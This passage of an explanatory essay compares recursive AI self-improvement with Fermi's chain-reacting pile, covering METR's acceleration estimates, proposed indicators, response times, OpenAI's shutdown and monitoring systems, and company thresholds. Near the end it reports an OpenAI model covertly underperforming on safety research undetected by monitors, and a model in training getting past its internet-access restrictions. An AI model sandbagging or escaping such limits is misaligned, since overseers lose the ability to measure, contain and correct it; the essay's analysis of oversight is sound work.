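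METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower, at 1.4, when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. METR's overall judgement that the pace has doubled also rests on evidence it could not publish. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central figure.

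If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI makes progress roughly two-thirds faster. With the same 80 percent share, AI makes progress only about a quarter faster if the overall pace is 1.3 times the old one, and more than twice as fast if it has tripled. The 80 percent is also uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

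According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These are the numbers most like Fermi's counts. Without them, an outsider can see that progress sped up but can hardly judge how the loop will develop. Anthropic's stated reason, which METR quotes, was that the information could help other developers go faster. This may well be true, and if so, publishing evidence of an acceleration could speed up progress further. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena the company, which might get the evidence to lawmakers without giving it to rivals.

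Anthropic's public reports can leave out important details. In August, the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

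### Rival explanations

Progress can accelerate without feedback. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, a blogger points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody attributed this to AI assistants, which were not yet good enough to help much. Anthropic's models went through a similar change in late 2025, from one steady pace to another twice as fast. METR may therefore have measured the effect of Anthropic adopting the same improvement in training later.

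Another blogger, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph with different trend lines in *dprkay's Shortform*. The data also fit quite well if Anthropic's scores jumped once, when it introduced its larger Mythos models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump with no change of pace does not fit the data. Mowshowitz notes that it could still explain the results from the public models alone, but not once METR had added the internal ones.

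A one-off improvement in training is like a stronger neutron source, which raises a pile's activity without bringing the pile any closer to critical. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, but thinks AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Most of its reasons for thinking so are redacted. The public evidence that progress accelerated is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that AI became the main cause is much weaker.

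Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that benchmark scores are evidence about self-improvement at all. A benchmark can include only problems that fit on a test, usually ones whose answers a computer can check, and companies now train models for exactly these problems. He accepts that the gains are real, but he cites a study from the summer in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents could set up the experiments, but they ignored feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed.

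Salvaggio also notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, and says that the company commissioned it. "Commissioned" suggests more control than Anthropic had, since METR took no money and kept the final say over its methods and conclusions. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during the period but turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. It is also unclear which result Anthropic would have wanted. Investors may like to hear that progress has doubled, but a doubling caused by AI is also a warning sign under Anthropic's safety policy.

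METR concedes part of his case by limiting its estimate to well-specified tasks and calling the link to wider abilities uncertain. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had already acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, though he defended them as commercially necessary.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* comes closest to a reply on the main point. It argues that most AI progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and only rarely from flashes of genius. It describes an experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

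But people had chosen that problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. Salvaggio's study and Anthropic's experiment are therefore compatible. AI agents can be excellent researchers when they are given a score to improve, but poor ones when they have to decide what counts as an answer. How far this limits the loop depends on how much of AI research can be scored, which METR's published figures do not show.

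### Why a share of code is not a multiplication factor

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This share does not measure how close the loop is to sustaining itself.

k compares one generation with the next, whereas a share of code compares two authors in the same period. Compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into the machine's own, have written nearly all machine code for decades without setting off an explosion. They made programmers far more productive, but a compiler does not go on to invent a better compiler.

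Much of the code also never feeds back into making models. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes helped customers but probably did little to make the next model better at research. Such code is like the neutrons that escape through the surface of a pile, which do not count towards k.

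Code volume is no better a guide. Anthropic calls its figure of eight times as much code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to convert that figure into a productivity gain for researchers. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a May survey, METR (2026) found that people who use AI tools typically said they worked three times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated such gains.

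Even a perfect measure of AI's share of research would not answer the main question. Suppose a company's staff produce 100 units of improvement a year, AI now produces another 100, and nothing else has changed. AI then contributes half the output, and progress is twice as fast. The table shows three such companies, with the same staff throughout.

| AI's contribution | Progress before AI | Now | After one more round | After two | In the long run |
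|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Rises by half as much each round | 100 | 200 | 250 | 275 | 300 |
| Rises by 1.5 times as much each round | 100 | 200 | 350 | 575 | No limit |

All three companies can truthfully report today that AI does half their research and has doubled the pace. Telling them apart requires knowing how much the next round will add.

More generally, if AI contributes a share s of the output and people contribute as much as before, progress is 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. A share of 80 percent makes it five times as fast, and 90 percent makes it ten times as fast. The formula resembles the one for the pile, and its reciprocal also falls to zero, but here zero means that AI does all the work. According to the growth equation, even a fully automated loop can have diminishing returns and slow down.

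Real research is also more complicated than adding two outputs. Cotra argues that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, and only algorithmic progress has sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments has grown no faster than before, labour must have risen by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find, so Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

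In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. Those figures agree surprisingly well, but the staff voted with emoji in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Cotra infers that further gains could compound very quickly. A sceptic could also cite the same calculation, since ten times the labour has only doubled overall progress, and the labour must keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

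### Fourteen indicators

Some of the missing data would be fairly easy to collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that companies, governments or independent groups could track. The table lists six that are relevant to the strength of the loop.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to reach a fixed test score | The pace of software progress | It mixes AI's contribution with people's |
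| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on the tasks and on how skilled the people are |
| How researchers divide their time | Which work AI has taken over | Saved time may go into less valuable work |
| Computing's share of research spending | A shift from human to machine labour | Companies also buy chips for larger training runs |
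| How companies divide their computing among activities | How much goes to running AI researchers | A company may run many models on work of little value |
| Actions that AI may take without approval | How far people have left the loop | Permission does not show how often AI uses it |

Most of the other indicators concern whether people can still supervise the work, such as how often AI systems sabotage experiments or hide mistakes, and how many defects get past different levels of review. Chan and colleagues stress that no indicator is enough by itself. If a company let AI make more of its high-stakes decisions while defects in AI's work were also rising, the combination would be more alarming than either trend alone. They also suggest that governments could collect the sensitive figures in confidence and publish industry-wide totals.

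In the growth equation, AI research accelerates when f × r exceeds 1, where f is the weight of AI labour in the total. Most of the indicators in the table track f. The first is the main one that helps estimate r, and only when combined with good figures for labour and experiments. Even if a company published nearly all 14, outsiders might be unable to tell whether r was 0.9 or 1.1. They could still see f approaching 1, at which point acceleration would depend on whether r exceeded 1.

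Carelessly collected numbers can be worse than none. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that readers could learn little about the overall level of risk from a staff survey on AI's usefulness, because the sample was small and the answer options were coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence.

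### What a year of data cannot settle

The theorem in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* implies that even better data, if it covers only a limited range, can neither confirm nor rule out a singular explosion. The theorem's two conditions concern all future loops, and data can cover only completed ones. A slower explosion is just as hard to rule out, because r could rise or fall outside the measured range.

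Anthropic's scores show how soon this limit matters. On METR's trend line they have been rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before October 2025. Suppose the pace changed once, from 15 to 29, and has been steady since, or suppose it rose smoothly from 15 to 43 over the year, which also adds 29 points. The two curves would never be more than 3.5 points apart during that year, and METR's alternative analyses differ by more than that, so the gap would be hidden. If both patterns continued for another year, the gap would grow to 28 points. If each point takes about 15 percent more efficiency or computing, as on the original index, that is a 50-fold difference.

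The result also depends on which curves are tried. In a study of whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI fitted seven kinds of curve to the data, from a straight line to an exponential. This comparison can detect acceleration, but it cannot show that a curve reaching infinity at a finite date fits best, because none of the seven does so. Similarly, an observer in Chicago who tried only exponentials could not have predicted that the pile would become critical at layer 57.

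The evidence that would most shift the odds is the gain in research speed from each new model, measured the same way several times in a row. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the loop has about 60 percent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. If that figure rose from 40 to 50 to 60 percent over successive models, the series would be the nearest equivalent to Fermi's falling reciprocal, while a declining series would be reassuring. But the 60 percent figure assumes that the engineers' productivity rose fourfold. If it rose only twofold, the figure is about 30 percent, so the error in a single estimate could easily be larger than the change from one model to the next.

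It would also help to know whether progress would keep its pace if spending on chips and staff levelled off, and whether agents are getting better at choosing problems as fast as they are at solving them. METR's researchers wrote in their July note that companies had released useful data over the previous six months but could release much more. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might end an acceleration early.

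### What to conclude from not knowing

Experts who look at the same evidence reach very different conclusions. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop where experts agreed that automated AI research could bring major strategic surprises but disagreed about how likely these were. People who accept that nobody can locate the threshold also disagree about what to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares take this ignorance as a reason to stop. Fermi could add the 57th layer because he had calculated what it would do. In their view, someone who could not do the calculation, and who knew that a pile might run away, should not have added it. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined a Fermi who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56, and suggested that this would have endangered students in Chicago.

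Tyrrell, the reader who replied to that post that Fermi had a powerful model, drew the opposite lesson. Tyrrell argued that Fermi's success shows the value of a precise theory, so it cannot support a forecast made without one. If a sceptic had told Fermi that some unforeseen event between layers 32 and 33 might invalidate his calculation, Fermi could fairly have asked where the mistake was. Tyrrell thought that Yudkowsky should likewise look for specific mistakes in Robin Hanson's economic forecasts, instead of giving general warnings about surprises.

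Hanson did not claim Fermi's precision either. In the same discussion he granted that economists' growth models were nowhere near as exact as the theory of fission, and said only that they seemed at least as constrained by evidence as Yudkowsky's ideas. Neither man could predict a threshold as Fermi did, and no one in the debate can yet.

Tyrrell's objection counts against using Chicago to predict an AI explosion, but much less against the case for stopping, which starts from the premise that we have no such model. That case still needs some reason to think a dangerous threshold exists, since people know little about the distant effects of almost every new technology and do not give them all up. In 2008 the reason was mostly an analogy. Now researchers have estimates of r that fall on both sides of 1, and have measured an acceleration that AI probably helps to drive. This evidence is too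 rough to locate a threshold, but it is enough to make one a serious possibility.

Another reader in 2008 asked what would happen if the estimates were slightly wrong. A reactor might still leave time to push the control rods back in, but something close to a bomb would not. This reader thought a sudden takeoff unlikely but considered AI safety work worthwhile because the possible catastrophe was so large. That seems a better way to reason from ignorance than demanding Fermi's precision before taking any precaution or treating the lack of that precision as proof of danger. A company can reasonably find the threshold by experiment if a mistake would be slow and reversible, but if it would be fast and permanent, even a modest chance of crossing the threshold is a strong reason not to go further until the measurements improve.

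## Stopping the process: control rods compared with the means of halting AI development

A reactor operator stops the reaction by inserting control rods, which contain boron, cadmium or another material that readily absorbs neutrons. Once enough rods are in the core, k falls below 1. In an emergency shutdown, called a scram, all the rods go in together.

The two equations for a reactor describe the first moments of a scram. Suppose the rods lower the reactivity, ρ, of a steadily running reactor from zero to −5 percent. The number of fragments that have yet to release delayed neutrons hardly changes at first, so the number of neutrons drops almost at once to β / (β − ρ) of its earlier level, or about 12 percent. After that it can fall only as fast as the fragments decay, eventually by a factor of e about every 80 seconds, so the delayed neutrons that give the operator time to respond when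 power is rising also slow the shutdown.

After control rods stop the chain reaction, radioactive fission fragments keep producing heat, about 6 percent of full power immediately after shutdown and about 1 percent a few hours later. At Fukushima in March 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel melted over the following days because the tsunami had cut power to the cooling systems. Halting AI development would similarly leave existing models to manage, because a company that stops training still has every model it has built. Those models would not fade over a few days as the heat from the fragments does.

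A modern reactor can scram before anyone notices the danger. Instruments release the rods when the power passes a set level, and in many reactors also when it rises too quickly. In many power stations, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so the rods drop in if the electricity fails. Fermi's team had an automatic rod and two cruder precautions. One physicist stood ready with an axe to cut the rope holding up a weighted rod, and three others waited above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over it.

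Reactor operators also have good reason to use these devices. A shutdown costs the owner money, which can tempt managers to delay it, but a wrecked reactor costs far more. An operator who stops one reactor doesn't have to worry that the owner of another will use the time to pull ahead.

### How much grows before a response takes effect

If a quantity doubles every D and a response takes R to work, then by the time it works the quantity has grown by a factor of

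2^(R / D)

The response time R includes the time people or instruments take to notice the problem, decide what to do and act. If a rod takes one second to drop and the reaction doubles every two minutes, the power rises by about 0.6 percent while the rod falls (2^(1/120) ≈ 1.006).

Suppose an institution takes six months to reach a decision about AI, and the quantity it worries about doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons have recently done. That quantity would grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, before the institution decided. The figure describes only the length of task that models can complete in METR's tests. Danger has no such unit, and over the same six months it might hardly change or might jump.

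The next table shows how strongly the result depends on both times.

| Response time | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 64 times |
| 2 years | 4 times | 102 times | 17 million times |

These figures assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 13 percent less time than the last, as in the earlier example with an r of 1.5, growth over six months would be 3.4 times instead of 3.2. Over two years it would be more than 20,000 times instead of 102, so acceleration matters far more when the response is slow.

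For AI, noticing an acceleration may take up much of the response time. Anthropic's scores began to rise faster after October 2025, and METR published its estimate of the acceleration in November 2026. The company knew sooner, but a government that relied on public evidence would have lost a year before it began to decide what to do.

### Stopping a model and pausing its training

OpenAI has built the nearest thing in AI to a scram, the emergency shutdown of a reactor. *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job that runs a model on the company's research computers, including the trial runs that models learn from. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Its designers also made it stop the output if the system itself goes down, just as a reactor's electromagnets release the control rods when the power fails.

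OpenAI's safety monitoring can automatically stop a model's run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. One program reads the model's step-by-step reasoning while others monitor its internal state, and they pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator that can page staff. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and the run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing as the work it monitors.

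Growth that doubles every 3.6 months adds about a hundredth of one percent in half an hour, so these devices are fast enough by that measure, although an agent can still do a lot of damage in that time. OpenAI's alerts also respond to suspicious behaviour by individual models, whereas a dangerous acceleration could consist entirely of models doing good research as their developers asked. A reactor's instruments can scram it if its power rises too fast, even when every part is working properly, and the alerts have no obvious equivalent.

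Pausing training is a larger step, and OpenAI took it in September 2026 after a model in training got past the restrictions on its internet access. According to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. The pause ended on 1 October, once OpenAI had finished its investigation and strengthened its defences.

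This shows that a leading company can stop its most valuable work at short notice. But 11 days is only a tenth of a 3.6-month doubling time, so even if all progress had stopped, the company would have lost about 7 percent growth. Its researchers could presumably also keep analysing results and writing code during the pause. OpenAI had found a specific fault that engineers could repair, so it knew when to start again. A company that paused because progress itself was too fast would need another test for when to resume.

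### Limits on chips and on speed

A control rod takes k below 1 and the reaction dies away, but in the growth equation a limit on chips only slows AI progress. Once AI does the research, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to C^p, where C is the stock of chips. If p is 0.6, halving C cuts the growth rate by 34 percent, and a government would have to remove about 98 percent of the chips to cut it by 90 percent. Neither step changes p or h, so r stays the same, and a loop that was accelerating would keep accelerating from a slower pace.

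A ban on new chips would be even weaker, because a software-only intelligence explosion by definition doesn't need them. The case for limiting chips is stronger if extra AI researchers cannot make up for a shortage of large experiments, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict on whether they can. Removing every chip would stop AI research, but it would also stop every other use of AI.

A limit on the speed of progress directly sets a minimum doubling time. Chan and colleagues include a "speed limit on capabilities growth" among their proposals to governments. The response-time relation can be used to choose the limit. Suppose a government needs six months to act and wants capability to grow by no more than half in that time. Then the doubling time D must be at least 6 / log₂ 1.5, or about 10 months. Growth at that rate would be roughly a third as fast as the recent growth in time horizons.

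A limit of this kind needs a measure that companies cannot easily game, but developers will probably learn to underperform on purpose on whatever measure regulators choose. OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one part of the measure. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Ai-today.org's AI-assisted summary of a company post, reports that OpenAI decided to publish how its models' perplexity has changed over time. OpenAI would use perplexity with other tests to decide when a model has reached one of a series of agreed thresholds. At each threshold, developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor the model, but has left open where the threshold should be and how to pass.

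### Company thresholds for self-improvement

The major developers already have thresholds of their own. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its 2023 policy for dangerous abilities, described a model that improves itself and so becomes able to make more improvements. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the framework's warning that a "concentrated burst of capability gains" could outstrip the company's ability to react. By 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all defined what they would count as dangerous automation of AI research. The table paraphrases the highest level in OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 versions and both levels in Google DeepMind's.

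| Framework | What counts as crossing the threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, in a single year | At least enough security to stop states from stealing the model, and probably a written case that risks from the model's own goals are under control |
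| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI that has sped up progress substantially beyond historical rates, or that could do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost | Stronger security, and a review of the safety case before large-scale use inside the company |

Only OpenAI's version requires the company to halt, and it also has the highest threshold for speed. Its example is a generation of models that takes four weeks instead of about five months. Because that pace must last several months, the company could build three or more new generations before it was sure it had reached the threshold. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, might give earlier warning, but people would have to agree that a model had passed it.

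The companies have also been changing their rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework. Anthropic's newer threshold is only a doubling of its earlier pace, and Cotra thinks Anthropic has already reached it. A twofold speed-up would have been well short of the threshold in OpenAI's 2025 wording. A revision can make a rule stricter, and one written after a serious incident may well do so. Still, any inspector would worry if a reactor's operator could reset the scram level while the power was approaching it.

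OpenAI has applied one of its highest thresholds, though for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported in August that a coming model called Astra might be able to break into well-defended systems by itself. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the "Critical" level, the first to do so, and described the stronger safeguards this required. The threshold worked more as a delay than as a scram, because the company had to do additional work before carrying on.

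An approach closer to nuclear licensing would make stopping the default. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that other dangerous industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that nobody has studied. The burden of proof would still be in the right place, since a missing document would stop the run without anyone having to prove that it was dangerous.

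### Calls for a brake

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to develop the means to pace automated AI research through international coordination. According to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI, the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. IFP, a Washington think tank, assessed the letter's argument and found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research. It thought the resulting acceleration and the risks were less well understood, but that some preparation was still worthwhile.

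The warning of 28 September came from more than 20 researchers, including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. This is the same paper by Chan and colleagues that supplied several estimates of r. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the researchers consider such an explosion far from certain. They ask governments to act anyway, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". This is an argument about response time. If R is much longer than D, a government has to prepare a way to halt development before it knows whether it will need one.

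Besides the speed limit, Chan and colleagues want auditors inside AI companies and mandatory reports on how much research AI does. They want governments to be able to shut down high-stakes experiments, which should be run on isolated networks. They also propose international agreements to slow progress if necessary, with verification methods worked out in advance, and emergency plans for a loss of control over AI. These proposals are not binding. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity, so the proposals don't commit even the companies where some of them hold senior posts.

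On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called instead for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (*We need to draw a line in the sand*, UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

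For now this is a plan for negotiations, and it binds nobody. Agreements among G20 leaders do not normally have the force of law, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The proposal also does not define what keeping control would require. People can formally have the right to stop a process that moves too fast for them to follow, as the operators at Chernobyl did when they pressed the emergency button. A compact would do more to keep people in control if it specified how quickly they must be able to detect a problem and halt the work.

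### Where AI differs from neutrons

Neutrons do not plan or hide, and although a neutron counter may break, the neutrons do not cause the fault. A control rod also works equally well whether or not it has worked before. AI systems, by contrast, have sometimes misreported their own work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) found that one of its models did worse on tasks presented as safety research than on matching tasks presented as capabilities work, and did not disclose this. The company's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance.

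The poorer work was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of them would have been defensible. The result shows that a model can distort a measurement people rely on, but it doesn't show that this model was trying to gain power or would resist a shutdown. If a model underperformed in the tests meant to trigger a threshold, the time to notice would lengthen without anyone knowing. Containing a model is no more certain than measuring it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that, after the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

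Competition would make stopping difficult even if every model were perfectly honest. A reactor has one operator, whereas several companies in several countries run their own AI loops, and none of them can stop the others. The response-time relation also implies that if one company pauses for six months while its rivals' capabilities double every 3.6 months, it falls behind by a factor of 3.2.

This helps explain why people who want to slow down often speed up. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (September 2026) describes how the company was using AI to work faster and reports that its chief scientist hoped the industry would slow down. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) adds that several AI executives joined a public call for a slower pace later that month. They can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still prefer racing to losing. A shared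 limit would resolve the conflict only if each company could check that the others were keeping to it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, argues that any slowdown would require companies to share information about their development, as well as tools to verify that information. Pesce's insurers would face the same problem, because they could price only the risks that companies disclosed.

The comparison can also be too pessimistic, because AI can help with safety research, whereas neutrons can't help build better control rods. According to OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company plans to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, while finding ways to keep people involved. Anthropic's agents have already done well on one alignment problem for which people had written a scoring rule. In some reactors,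 the physics of the fuel limits the reaction, but an AI system could do something more useful by finding a flaw in its successor before anyone switched it on.

AI could also shorten the response time. OpenAI's automated investigator already reads far more of its models' reasoning than its staff could. If AI halves both the doubling time and the time people need to detect a problem, decide and act, R / D stays the same, and so does the growth before the response. This would require decisions to get faster as well as detection, but AI seems more likely to speed up monitoring than negotiations between governments.

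How much AI can help with safety research depends partly on whether models do the work as well as they can. OpenAI's model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks, the kind of work that would have to speed up for safety measures to keep pace with AI development. A company that plans to hand this work to AI therefore needs a way to check the results without relying on the same model's account of them.
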